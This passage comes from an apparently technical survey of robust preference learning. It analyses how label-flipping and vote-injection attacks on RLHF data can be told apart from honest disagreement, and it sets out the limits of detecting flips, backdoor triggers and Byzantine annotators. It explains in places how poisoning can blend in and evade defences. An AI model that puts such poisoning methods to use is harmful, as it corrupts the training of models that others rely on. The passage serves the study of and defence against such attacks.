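where s is the largest potential harm among the pairs that remain. Trimming pays off when a few pairs could do far more damage than the others. If all pairs could do equal damage, as with three responses that each have a free score, Trim-K has no basis for choosing. An attacker who flipped 10% of the labels might see all of them survive, and they would then make up 11.1% of the smaller dataset.

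Yang and colleagues bound the error in the model's parameters by dividing the bound on the gradient error by the curvature of the loss, which can be tiny. Their main experiment uses 384 features scaled to length 1. If the comparisons vary along all 384 dimensions, the smallest curvature is at most 1/384, so the bound on the parameter error is at least 384 times the bound on the gradient error. They also study adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which increases the curvature but introduces its own bias.

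The measured errors were much smaller. Yang and colleagues trained on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit and flipped 30% of them, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a policy trained on clean data, where zero means no damage. When the attack flipped exactly the pairs with the largest potential harm, the divergence was 0.155 for DPO, 0.064 for the softer version and 0.018 for Trim-K. Against an attack aimed at a particular policy, DPO with the added penalty reached 0.130, and trimming reduced that only to 0.118. With fewer flips, trimming could do more harm by discarding good data than the attack did.

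### Reliability weights and the limit on spotting a flip

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO), give each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1. If Bradley-Terry gives the observed label probability p, RW-DPO uses

w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p).

The label counts as usual at w = 1, carries no information at w = 1/2, and counts as a vote for the other response at w = 0.

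The algorithm begins with an ordinary DPO fit, which establishes the assumption that most labels are right. Without that assumption, the data would fit equally well if every label were wrong and the reward were reversed. The algorithm then measures how strongly the fit contradicts each label, relative to the typical spread of the score differences. Labels that the fit supports or only mildly contradicts keep a weight of 1, and the others lose weight. The algorithm refits with these weights and repeats. A penalty discourages low weights, but the penalty levels off. Once a label's weight has fallen far enough, the weight therefore drops to zero and the algorithm reverses the label.

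Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well any such method can work. Suppose an analyst knows the true reward exactly, sees one label, and considers it equally likely to be intact or flipped. The true lead of one response over the other is d. An intact label favours the leader with probability σ(d), and a flipped label favours it with probability 1 − σ(d). The best rule is to call a label flipped when it goes against the leader, and this rule is wrong with probability

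1 / (1 + exp|d|).

That is 27% at a lead of 1 and 5% at a lead of 3. For two equally good responses, it is 50%.

Usually fewer than half of the labels are flipped, which makes it harder to tell whether a particular label was. Suppose someone flipped 10% of the labels at random, and honest annotators choose A over B 70% of the time. Of every 100 votes, about 27 are honest votes for B and 7 are votes for A that were flipped to B. An analyst who treats every vote for B as flipped is wrong about four times out of five. At this flip rate, a vote for B is more likely flipped than honest only if honest annotators choose A more than 90% of the time.

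Identifying every flip in a dataset requires making no mistakes. The expected number of mistakes among n labels with lead d is about n × e^(−d), which is small only when d is larger than ln n. Luo and colleagues prove that leads slightly above ln n on every comparison are enough. They also prove that if the leads on a fixed share of comparisons stay below some limit, the chance of finding every flip falls to zero as n grows. For the 19,852 comparisons in their language-model experiment, ln n is 9.9, a lead at which honest people would disagree about once in 20,000 votes.

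RW-DPO also has a positive guarantee for rewards that are linear in known features. The attacker may flip a fixed share of the labels, choosing them by their features but without seeing the honest votes. The method recovers the direction of the reward (the relative importance of the features) and finds nearly all the flips. This requires the initial DPO fit to point in nearly the right direction. It also requires the true leads to grow faster than ln n as data accumulates, so that honest people become almost unanimous about nearly every pair.

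In simulations, Luo and colleagues flipped labels only where the true lead was at least 3.5. RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the others. It did worse when they trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, at settings that the guarantee does not cover, and randomly flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels. There it flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the others.

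Even so, RW-DPO produced a good policy. A separate reward model compared its answers with those of DPO trained on clean labels, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. With 30% of labels flipped, RW-DPO won 55.1% of these comparisons and ordinary DPO won 34.5%. But RW-DPO also won 52.8% with no labels flipped, so it must help in some way besides undoing flips. A rival method, PLC-DPO, mixes each label with its opposite according to how strongly the model contradicts it. Its win rates were almost the same, yet its corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than random corrections would. Better answers are therefore weak evidence that a method has found the flipped labels.

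### Why random flips do less harm than targeted ones

The language-model experiment used random flips, which are the easier kind. If every label has the same chance ρ of a flip, the share of votes for A over B changes from p to

1/2 + (1 − 2ρ)(p − 1/2).

Flipping each label at random with probability ρ moves every share towards 50% by the same factor, and every majority survives as long as ρ is below one half. When all pairs are sampled equally, the ranking depends on each option's average win rate. These averages move towards 50% by the same factor too, so the ranking cannot change. For example, suppose the honest shares are 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 84.5% for A over C. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels lowers the fitted lead of A over B from 0.847 to 0.458 but keeps A first.

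An attacker who can choose which labels to flip needs only slightly more than 9.1% of the dataset to put B first.

Luo and colleagues describe the same contrast for rewards built from features. If the features vary symmetrically in all directions, random flips shrink the learned reward without changing its direction. An adversary can concentrate flips on comparisons where the true reward disagrees with some other reward, so that the labels support the other reward. In a symmetric dataset, two rewards that point 18 degrees apart disagree on only 10% of comparisons. Ordinary DPO moves towards the wrong reward, and RW-DPO stays close to it if it starts there.

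Their simulations included label flips tied to a feature irrelevant to the true preference. The learned reward direction was off by about 34 degrees on average with DPO, 32 with RW-DPO, and about 9 with training on clean labels. RW-DPO reduced the total error from 0.67 to 0.53 of the true reward's size, so most of its improvement was in the reward's scale, although the attack had mainly damaged the direction.

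### A sincere 30% minority

These methods are guaranteed to get close to the right reward only if honest data would lead the model there. Ni and Lai explicitly assume that the true reward belongs to the model class and that honest choices follow it through a known formula. Bukharin, Mandal, Oh, Luo and their colleagues make equivalent assumptions. Yang and colleagues assume less, because their bounds measure the distance to whatever DPO would learn from clean labels. If DPO would learn the wrong reward from honest people, these bounds guarantee that Trim-K ends up near that wrong reward.

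The table shows what several methods do with the votes in the running example if every vote is sincere. R3M uses λ = 0.5, trimming assumes ε = 10%, and RW-DPO uses the settings from the language-model experiment.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Votes for C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed shares | 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% of the pair |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry fit | 64% | 64% | 76% | kept in full |
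| R3M | 71% | 71% | 86% | kept, with a capped push |
| RW-DPO | 73% | 73% | 88% | weight cut to about 0.75 |
| Trimmed maximum likelihood | 76% | 76% | 91% | all discarded |

Every robust method in the table predicts the contest between A and C less accurately than the ordinary fit. C's wins over A contradict the fitted scores more than any other votes, and they make up exactly 10% of the dataset (30% of the votes on one of the three pairs). An analyst who allows for 10% corruption therefore discards all of them but keeps the minority votes in the other two pairs, although the people who cast those votes were equally sincere.

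RW-DPO can go further and reverse the minority votes in all three pairs if the analyst sets it to flag milder contradictions and reverse labels sooner (a cut of 0.25 and a saturation weight of 0.3, in the paper's terms). The dataset then looks unanimous, and the fitted leads grow without limit. The RW-DPO guarantee does not rule this out because it assumes that honest disagreement disappears as the dataset grows, and a lasting 30% minority violates that assumption.

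If someone had instead tampered with the A–C votes, and the honest share there was 84.5%, the same table would look like a success because R3M's 71%, 71% and 86% would be close to the truth. That would be partly luck, since the same setting would predict 77% for A over B on untampered data with those honest shares. The methods give the same output in both cases because they receive the same votes.

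A comes first in every row of the table, but in Xing's example of uneven attention, the ordinary fit wrongly puts B ahead of A by 0.12. Trimming 10% of the dataset removes only votes for C and leaves B ahead by 0.05, so a policy trained on the trimmed reward with τ = 0.1, from equal starting probabilities, would still choose B more often than A.

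## Why misfit and corruption can produce the same data

A better algorithm could not solve the problem that robust methods have with a sincere minority, because if two explanations give every possible dataset the same probability, nothing computed from the data can distinguish them.

Suppose a test for tampering raises a false alarm on 5% of honest datasets. An attack that produces the same distribution of votes also sets off the alarm 5% of the time, so the test misses 95% of such attacks. A more sensitive test raises both alarm rates equally, so the false-alarm rate and the miss rate always add up to 100%, as they would if the analyst tossed a coin. Likewise, an analyst who starts by thinking an attack is half as likely as honest misfit will still think so after a million votes, because the votes are equally probable under both.

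*STAR-GRPO* (2026) proves a version of this for reward scores, where responses can earn extra reward through the way they present their content. The proof compares a world where every response is clean with one where every response is attacked and would score lower by an amount B in a standard format. The observed scores have the same distribution in both worlds, however large B is, so no detector that uses only those scores can be reliable in both. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about testing a model's behaviour, and adds that more data from the same kind of test does not by itself solve the problem.

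### Three histories of the same votes

At least three quite different histories lead to the 70% shares in the running example.

In one case, the annotators form two honest groups. Seventy percent rank the responses A, B, C, and the other 30% rank them C, B, A. Everyone votes according to their own ranking, so each of the three comparisons splits 70 to 30.

Sabotage could also explain the data. Suppose all honest annotators rank the responses A, B, C, but 30% of the annotators are malicious and reverse every answer. Each comparison again splits 70 to 30. Even a record of who cast each vote would not distinguish sabotage from two honest groups with opposite rankings, since in both cases the same 30% of people consistently put C first.

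In the last history, the honest population follows Bradley-Terry. A leads B by 0.576 and B leads C by 0.576, so A gets 64% of the honest labels against B, B gets 64% against C, and A gets 76% against C. An attacker then switches 6 of every 100 labels on each pair, from B to A, from C to B, and from A to C. The first two shares rise to 70% and the third falls to 70%.

These histories call for different policies. If the votes were replaced, the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit happens to recover the honest reward exactly, because the attacker's changes cancel out in each response's total wins. With τ = 1 and equal starting probabilities, a policy trained on that reward produces A 53% of the time. If there was sabotage, honest people are unanimous and the policy should produce A almost always. If there are two honest groups, the right policy depends on how much each group cares, as with the Pell Grant,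 and C could give the higher total value.

### The mixture index of fit

An analyst can at least calculate how much corruption it would take to explain the data without any misfit. Rudas, Clogg and Lindsay (1994), in *A New Index of Fit Based on Mixture Methods*, proposed writing the observed distribution as

(1 − π) × a distribution that the model can produce + π × any distribution at all.

The mixture index of fit, π*, is the smallest share of the data whose removal makes the model fit exactly. The mixture formula that defines it has the same form as the one for injected corruption, with π in place of ε.

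For the running example, suppose an analyst removes x of every 100 votes on each pair. As shown earlier, A's odds over C are too low for Bradley-Terry, which multiplies the other two odds. The most efficient removals are therefore votes for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. The fit becomes exact when

((70 − x) / 30)² = 70 / (30 − x),

which gives x ≈ 11.6. The remaining votes split 58.4 to 30 on the first two pairs and 70 to 18.4 on the last. In percentages, these honest shares are about 66%, 66% and 79%.

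If the attacker replaces votes, each change takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. The condition is then

((70 − x) / (30 + x))² = (70 + x) / (30 − x),

which gives x ≈ 6.0, about half as many. Replacement has its own index in the social sciences. Kuha and Firth, in *On the index of dissimilarity for lack of fit*, describe it as the smallest proportion of observations that would have to move to other categories to match the fitted model. At the maximum-likelihood fit it is 6% here.

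Both calculations spread the corruption evenly over the pairs, but an attacker who targeted only the A–C votes could produce the same shares with less corruption. Injected votes would make up 17.1% of that pair's votes, or 5.7% of the dataset, while replaced votes would make up 14.5%, or 4.8% of the dataset. The 4.8% figure is below 6% because, as Kuha and Firth point out, maximum likelihood does not generally minimise the number of observations that would have to move.

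| Possible history | Honest shares (A–B, B–C, A–C) | Corrupted votes | Honest lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest groups | 70%, 70%, 70% | none | differs between the groups |
| Sabotage | 100%, 100%, 100% | 30% of every pair | unlimited |
| Replacement on every pair | 64%, 64%, 76% | 6% of every pair | 0.576 |
| Injection on every pair | 66%, 66%, 79% | 11.6% of every pair | 0.667 |
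| Replacement on A–C only | 70%, 70%, 84.5% | 14.5% of A–C | 0.847 |

π* measures misfit as well as corruption, so a large value is not evidence of corruption. Rudas and colleagues used the index in both ways. In a table of hair and eye colour for 592 people, they tested the model that the two are unrelated and found a π* of about 30%. They described this share of people as "outside the model (or as misclassified)". Hair and eye colour are related, so the natural reading is that the model is wrong. For a table of income and number of children covering 25,263 cases, π* was about 10%, and they thought recording errors of that size were reasonable. The calculation does not distinguish between these readings, which depend on what people already know about hair and eye colour and about surveys.

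Malloy, Alfeld and Barford (2015), in *Contamination Estimation via Convex Relaxations*, treat misfit as corruption. They calculate the smallest number of records that must be removed for the rest to match a model of normal data, and use it as a lower bound on contamination. The bound is valid only if the model is right. It can also be far too low because, as they note, contamination that follows the model is undetectable. Suppose the honest vote shares are 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 84.5% for A over C, and an attacker lowers A's share over B to 60% and its share over C to 77.8%. Bradley-Terry fits the result perfectly, so π* is zero, although the attacker has changed 10% of the A–B votes and halved A's lead over B.

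The estimate from a finite sample, however, tends to be too high, because random variation looks like misfit. Reiczigel, Ispány and colleagues (2018), in *Bias-corrected estimation of the Rudas-Clogg-Lindsay mixture index of fit*, simulated tables with 70 cells in which the model was exactly right. The average estimate of π* was 29% with 700 observations and still 11% with 7,000. An analyst who took the raw estimate as a corruption rate would wrongly conclude that someone had tampered with the data. Their resampling method removes most of this bias.

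### Trading corruption against misfit

So far each calculation has attributed the whole problem to one cause. In general, both may be present. Replaced votes move each share by at most ε, and the honest shares lie within δ of the best-fitting reward's predictions. Some reward must therefore come within ε + δ of every observed share. In the running example no reward comes closer than 0.06 on all three pairs, so

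ε + δ ≥ 0.06.

The 0.06 can be divided between ε and δ in any way. If the honest shares were 68%, 68% and 72%, then ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.04. If they were 66%, 66% and 74%, then ε is 0.04 and δ is 0.02. Econometricians call the line ε + δ = 0.06 a falsification frontier, because any smaller total contradicts the data. The inequality also holds for injected votes, but the bound is too low in that case, since with no misfit ε must be at least 0.116.

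The data give no upper bound on ε + δ, because an attack can hide misfit. Suppose the honest shares are 75%, 75% and 65%, which miss the closest reward by 11 points. An attacker who switches 5 of every 100 votes on each pair can bring all three shares to 70%, which reduces the observed misfit to 6 points. Here ε + δ is 0.16, yet the dataset is the same as before. A modest observed misfit therefore does not establish that either the honest misfit or the corruption is modest.

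### Offsets and defaults

The same ambiguity appears in the formulas researchers use for the two faults. R3M adds an offset for corruption to the log odds of a choice. Xing's model of inattentive but honest annotators adds a term for habits, called the default, in the same place. At full attention, the two equations are identical. Bukharin and colleagues, who proposed R3M, describe the offset as the annotator's bias and note that someone may also introduce it on purpose.

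R3M separates offsets from rewards by assuming that most offsets are zero. Its theory also limits the size of the offsets and rewards, which Bukharin and colleagues say is necessary to make the model identifiable. Suppose the honest reward gives A a lead of 1.695 over C. A–C votes split 70 to 30 if every A–C comparison has an offset of 0.847 in C's favour, or if about 17 in every 100 have a huge one and the rest have none. Each comparison produces a single vote, so the two cases generate the same data. R3M's assumption that most offsets are zero favours the second case.

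That assumption separates disturbances by how rare they are, not by whether they are malicious or sincere. A sincere systematic error can be rare, for example if annotators misjudge only answers that contain tables. An attacker with enough accounts can affect every comparison of a chosen pair.

Without any such assumption, the votes say nothing about the reward. Xing proves this in one line. Take any reward and any levels of attention, and set each pair's default to

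observed log odds − attention × difference in reward.

The model then reproduces every choice share exactly. For example, suppose attention is full and the reward reverses the majority order, with C at 2, B at 1 and A at 0. In the running example, defaults of 1.847 towards A on the A–B pair, 1.847 towards B on the B–C pair and 2.847 towards A on the A–C pair produce all three 70% shares. On this account, C is the best response and annotators choose A out of habit.

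Without defaults, the response that wins the majority must have the higher reward, because attention cannot be negative. But the votes still don't determine the size of the gap. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit the running example with attention of 0.847, 0.847 and 0.424 on the three pairs. Rewards of 100, 1 and 0 fit equally well if annotators' attention is almost zero when A is one of the options. Xing concludes that a larger reward model, a Bayesian prior or more votes of the same kind cannot by themselves recover the reward.

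An older result applies to behaviour in general. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a learner cannot work out from someone's behaviour alone both what they want and how they turn their wants into actions. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because some wrong explanations with very harmful consequences are about as simple as the true one. The sabotage history is an example, since a malicious annotator who thinks A is best and votes for C behaves exactly like an honest one who thinks C is best. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs assumptions about what people value that observation cannot supply.

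### Misspecification as corruption in bandits

A designer who cares only about performance might not need to know whether misfit or corruption is the cause, and research on bandits takes this approach. In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses an action and receives a noisy reward, with the goal of keeping regret low. A linear bandit algorithm models each action's average reward as a weighted sum of d known features.

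*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) treats misspecification as a form of corruption. Suppose the true average reward of an action is 0.52 and the closest linear model predicts 0.50. The system would receive the same rewards if the model were right and an adversary added 0.02 every time the system chose that action. An algorithm that tolerates such an adversary therefore also tolerates the misfit.

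There are two ways to add up the corruption over T rounds. The strong measure, C, counts only the distortion of the action that the system actually chose. The weak measure, C∞, counts the largest distortion of any action in each round, so it is never smaller than C. They correspond to an adversary who sees the chosen action before deciding how much to distort its reward, and one who must decide beforehand. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable regret is of order

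d√T + dC under the strong measure, and d√T + √d × C∞ under the weak one.

Liu and colleagues give one algorithm that achieves either rate if it knows the relevant total. The algorithm must choose its actions at random to benefit from the weak measure, because an adversary that can predict the action is not limited by having to commit beforehand.

With 25 features, a million rounds and a distortion of 0.01 on every action in every round, both totals are 10,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the corruption term is 0.25 per round under the strong bound and 0.05 under the weak one. The d√T term is 0.025 per round and shrinks as the rounds accumulate, but the corruption term doesn't. This is true whether the 0.01 comes from model error or an adversary.

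Knowing that the cause is misfit can still help, if the analyst also knows its form. Liu and colleagues study models that are accurate for good actions and less so for bad ones, with an error of at most ρ times the action's shortfall from the best. The total distortion C is then at most ρ times the regret. Substituting this into the strong bound gives, roughly,

regret ≤ d√T + dρ × regret.

If dρ is below one half, the regret is at most 2d√T, so the misfit at most doubles the bound. This argument works for ρ up to order 1/d. A specialised algorithm can handle ρ up to order 1/√d, and Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. Treating misfit as general corruption therefore gives up this extra tolerance. With 100 features, and ignoring constants, the tolerated error falls from around 10% of the shortfall to around 1%.

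The reduction also doesn't settle which reward to use when measuring regret. The corruption problem uses the linear reward, because the distortions are false, while the misspecification problem uses the actual reward, including the part that the linear model misses. The two measures of regret differ by at most twice the distortion in each round, which hardly matters when the distortion is 0.01. The difference matters a great deal in the sabotage example, where 30% of the votes may not express anybody's real preferences.

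Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, apply the idea to comparisons by users who are honest but initially unsure what they like. Each user's error enters the log odds as an added term, as in R3M, and shrinks as the user gains experience. Cheng and colleagues call this mathematically equivalent to a restricted form of adversarial corruption. They prove a lower bound on regret of the same order as the known bounds for arbitrary corruption, even though these errors fade and each one only nudges a choice probability, while an attacker can reverse a vote outright. They take this only as a hint that the two are equally difficult, because the earlier bounds concern somewhat different problems.

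### Planted triggers and natural features

Research on backdoors suggests that the text in a real dataset's comparisons does not necessarily reveal an attack. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a pattern, called a trigger, to a small share of the training examples so that the trained model gives a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data, a trigger is indistinguishable from an ordinary feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The labels stayed correct and the pictures were plausible, but adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained model towards "cat". They also found a trigger nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model trained on the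 untouched dataset answer "tennis ball". An attacker could exploit this without access to the training data.

Suppose answers that end with a friendly offer of more help win most of their comparisons. Annotators may like the offer, or someone may have planted votes so that any answer with that ending scores well. The reward model learns to give the ending the same bonus in both cases.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, show that even perfect knowledge of clean data may not be enough to detect an attack. Their detector sees the full training set and knows the exact distribution of clean records, but doesn't know what the attack looks like. If there are infinitely many possible records, then for every detector there is some clean distribution and some attack against which it does no better than chance.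 If there are finitely many, the detector needs a training set that grows with the square root of their number. For example, there are 10²⁰ possible five-word texts from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. If an attack's records may overlap with the clean distribution by up to 10%, and the detector may be wrong 10% of the time, then by their formula it needs at least about four billion examples.

This theorem does not apply to the running example because the example has only six kinds of record, one for each possible winner of each pair. An analyst who knew the honest shares could compare them with the observed ones, but nobody knows the honest shares. For longer texts, the theorem applies and the honest shares are also unknown. Pichler and colleagues stress that their result rules out only universal detection, and that detectors built for particular kinds of attack can work.

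### What assumptions about attackers add

A reasonable objection is that the theorem relies on attackers who can choose arbitrary distributions. Real attackers have limited budgets and particular goals, and they often act together, so their votes should form patterns that honest mistakes do not.

Honest mistakes can be systematic, so the objection rests on a false assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets systematically pushed judgements in a particular direction. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random mistakes would mostly cancel out. A pattern in the votes is therefore evidence of an attack only if honest people would be unlikely to produce it, which has to be argued separately for each pattern.

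| Claim about real attacks | Assumption it adds | Honest data that break it | Attacks that break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| They affect few comparisons | Honest biases are common or absent | A habit that matters only for rare formats | Many accounts, or a whole pair of responses |
| Their votes contradict the other votes | Honest people agree with one reward | A sincere minority | Votes that fit another reward equally well |
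| Their votes are coordinated | Honest annotators err independently | Shared training, instructions or tastes | Attackers who mostly vote sincerely |
| Their examples look unusual inside the model | Clean examples form one cluster | Unusual but honest examples | Triggers designed to blend in |
| Their trigger has the strongest effect | No natural feature has a stronger one | Features like the tennis ball | A trigger weaker than some natural feature |

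Khaddaj and colleagues chose the last assumption for their defence. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. The defence finds the training examples that share the strongest feature and removes them. They argue that if a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor itself, so a defence has no reason to flag the trigger first. This makes sense if the goal is to remove dangerous features whatever their origin, but the defence can't show whether an attack took place, because the strongest feature in a clean dataset meets the same definition.

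Evaluations often hide this problem. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all the defences they reviewed were tested only on models with backdoors, with no false alarm rate reported for clean models. A defence can score well on such a test by flagging any strong or unusual feature.

Assumptions about attackers also differ from assumptions about honest people because attackers can read them and adapt. Annotators who overlook wrong doses do not change their habits when a researcher publishes a test for inattention, but Khaddaj and colleagues cite attacks designed to defeat defences that rely on poisoned examples looking unusual inside the model. An assumption that correctly described last year's attacks may therefore fail against the next one, and the votes may not show that it has failed.

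## Telling honest minorities from malicious annotators

Many preference datasets record a prompt, two responses and the winner, but not who chose it. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) weights comparisons by each annotator's estimated reliability. It uses MultiPref, which has an identifier for every annotator, and HelpSteer2, which has none. For HelpSteer2, the method has to use each annotation's index as a rough substitute.

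With identifiers, an analyst can compare each person's answers. Suppose each annotator in the running example judges all three pairs. If every answer were an independent draw with the same 70% odds, 21% of annotators would give circular answers, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If the annotators instead formed the two opposed groups described earlier, none would. The analyst can therefore tell whether annotators are inconsistent individually or disagree with one another, but not whether a dissenting 30% is sincere or malicious.

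### Asking the same person twice

An annotator who clicks at random is easy to catch by repeating comparisons. Over 20 repeated comparisons, a random clicker gives the same answer both times on about 10, and has only a 2% chance of doing so on 15 or more. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, and estimate that light repetition would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

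Honest people fail such tests too. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The typical PRISM annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the near-identical pairs they rated. Bradley-Terry predicts this inconsistency. Someone who chooses A over B with probability 70% each time gives the same answer twice only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so a pass mark of 15 out of 20 would exclude about 91% of such people.

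Saboteurs who follow written instructions would get full marks.

### What a longer record buys

A long record does limit how far saboteurs can go without standing out. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, consider many sources that each supply k samples. A share ε of the sources is malicious and may see everyone else's data before acting. Each honest source draws from a distribution within η of the target, which for a two-way choice means that its choice share is at most η away. The best achievable error is of order

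η + ε/√k,

even with unlimited sources.

Suppose every honest annotator prefers the shorter answer on 70% of prompts, and each judges 100 prompts. Their individual shares will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. A saboteur who never picks the shorter answer falls 15 standard deviations below the average, but one who picks it 61% of the time falls only about two below and is hard to distinguish from an honest annotator. If 10% of annotators use the second strategy, they lower the pooled share by 0.9 points. If the data lacks annotator identifiers, individual shares can't be calculated, so the same 10% could pick the longer answer every time and lower the pooled share by 7 points.

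The η term does not shrink with longer records or more people, because honest sources may all differ from the target in the same direction. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) describes the honest sources as users whose data differ slightly, but annotators may differ a lot. If 70% always choose A over B and 30% never do, the minority is 70 points from the pooled share, so η is 0.7 and the bound is useless.

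### Byzantine workers

Research on distributed learning studies malicious participants alongside honest ones that differ from one another. A central server trains one model on data held by many machines (workers). At each step, every worker uses its own data to calculate how the model's parameters should change (the gradient) and sends the result to the server, which combines the messages. A worker is called Byzantine if it may send anything, collude with others and have access to every other worker's messages.

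In reward learning, the annotators correspond to the workers. An annotator's comparisons are the local data, and the gradient is the combined effect of those comparisons on the scores. Workers with different data correspond to annotators who sincerely disagree.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, show that standard defences can fail when workers hold different data, even if nobody attacks. These defences rely on there being a typical worker, which may not be the case. If 51 workers send +1 and 50 send −1, the average is about 0 but the median is +1. In one experiment, Karimireddy et al. trained a classifier of handwritten digits when some digits were rare and different workers held different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy. Taking the median of the proposed changes to each parameter reached 80.4%, because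 the model learned the most common digits and ignored the rest.

They also designed an attack called mimic, in which every Byzantine worker copies one honest worker. In annotation, the equivalent is a set of accounts that copy one sincere person with unusual tastes. No filter can recognise the copies by their content. With 5 of 25 workers copying, a defence called Krum, which picks the message closest to its neighbours, fell to 37% accuracy, while plain averaging kept 93%. Averaging the messages in random pairs before applying Krum raised its accuracy to 53%. This step, called bucketing, blends unusual workers' messages with others, but a Byzantine worker corrupts its pair's average, so the share of bad messages can double.

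### Two worlds with the same messages

Some error remains whatever rule the server uses. Karimireddy and colleagues prove this with two worlds that the server cannot tell apart. A small example shows how the proof works. Ten annotators each report how many points better A is than B. Nine report 0 and one reports 5. The goal is to find the number x that minimizes the honest annotators' average loss, where each annotator's loss is half the squared distance between x and their report.

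If all ten annotators are sincere, the best x is their average, 0.5. If the tenth is lying, the best x for the other nine is 0. The learner receives the same ten reports either way, so it has to give the same answer. Answering 0 or 0.5 risks an error of 0.5, so the best compromise is 0.25, which is wrong by 0.25 in both cases. Asking the same annotators again or recruiting more in the same proportions would not help.

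In general, let ε be the malicious share, let μ be the curvature of the loss, and let ζ² be a limit on honest disagreement, measured as the average squared distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average. The proof gives a share ε of the workers a gradient that differs from the others' by ζ/√ε. Whether those workers are honest changes the best answer by √ε × ζ/μ, and the learner cannot avoid an error of half that distance in at least one world. The excess loss is then at least

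εζ² / (8μ).

Karimireddy and colleagues print 4 instead of 8, which does not change how the error grows. In the small case, ε = 0.1, ζ² = 2.5 and μ = 1, so the bound is 0.031. It doubles if either the malicious share or the squared disagreement among honest people doubles. Karimireddy and colleagues also give an algorithm whose error is of the same order, so the bound cannot be much improved.

The bound disappears if one setting of the model is best for every honest worker. Honest gradients all shrink to zero as the model approaches that setting, so messages that don't shrink stand out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the exact optimum if the malicious share is small enough, and they argue that very large models usually meet the condition. But even a large reward model doesn't meet it when sincere people vote in opposite directions on the same pair, because the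 model gives each pair only one score difference, which can't fit both votes.

### The breakdown point 1/(2 + B²)

A fixed limit on disagreement is unrealistic even for ordinary regression, where honest gradients can move further apart as the model gets worse. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore assume that

average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean ≤ G² + B² × (length of the mean gradient)².

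G limits the disagreement that remains at the honest optimum, where the mean gradient is zero. B limits how fast disagreement grows as the model moves away from that optimum. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

ε < 1 / (2 + B²),

and that below this breakdown point the excess loss is at least G²/(8μ) × ε / (1 − (2 + B²)ε).

The limit is one half when B = 0 and one third when B = 1. B equals 1 when half of the honest workers send gradients that point towards the optimum and the other half, who have no relevant data, send gradients close to zero. The mean gradient is then half as long as an informed worker's, and every honest worker's gradient is that same distance from the mean.

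Suppose 99 annotators judge A and B: 33 want A far ahead, 33 want them tied, and 33 have almost no opinion. If the 33 who want A ahead are malicious, half of the 66 honest annotators have an opinion, so B is about 1. The same is true if the 33 who want a tie are malicious. The analyst cannot tell these cases apart, and the first group can demand any lead for A, however large, so the error is unbounded.

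Attackers only need to match the number of honest annotators who have a firm view on the question. If those annotators are a share q of the honest ones, attackers match them when ε, the attackers' share of all annotators, equals q(1 − ε). In this set-up q = 1/(1 + B²), which gives ε = 1/(2 + B²). If only one honest annotator in ten notices a wrong dose in a medical answer, B² is 9, and attackers need to make up only one annotator in eleven.

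The lower bound also rises steeply near the limit. With 30% malicious workers, raising B from 0 to 1 quadruples it. Allouah and colleagues ran an experiment in which each of ten honest workers held images of only one digit. Every robust rule they tested failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine.

More computation reduces only part of the error. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, divide the error into a Byzantine error that never vanishes and an optimisation error that does. Measured by the length of the gradient, the Byzantine error is at least of order √(ρε) × ζ, where ρ depends on how well the server's rule combines messages. This bound does not depend on the number of workers or training steps. They also prove that, for the kind of loss that neural networks have, with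 noisy gradients, halving the optimisation error takes about 16 times as many gradient calculations. The share of those calculations due to Byzantine workers does not fall as more workers join. Their algorithms match both limits for such losses, up to logarithmic factors.

### Where annotators differ from workers

An annotator has less power than a Byzantine worker, who can send a number of any size. One vote on a pair can push the score difference by at most 1, so errors in predicted choice shares stay limited, although errors in the scores may not. If the 30% who put C first in the running example could be either sincere or saboteurs, the honest share for A over B is either 70% or 100%. An analyst who predicts 85% is off by 15 points in both cases, and any other prediction could be off by more.

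The theory also defines success as minimising the average loss of the honest workers. Its guarantees, like those for robust reward learning, therefore do not help when honest data alone would lead to the wrong reward.
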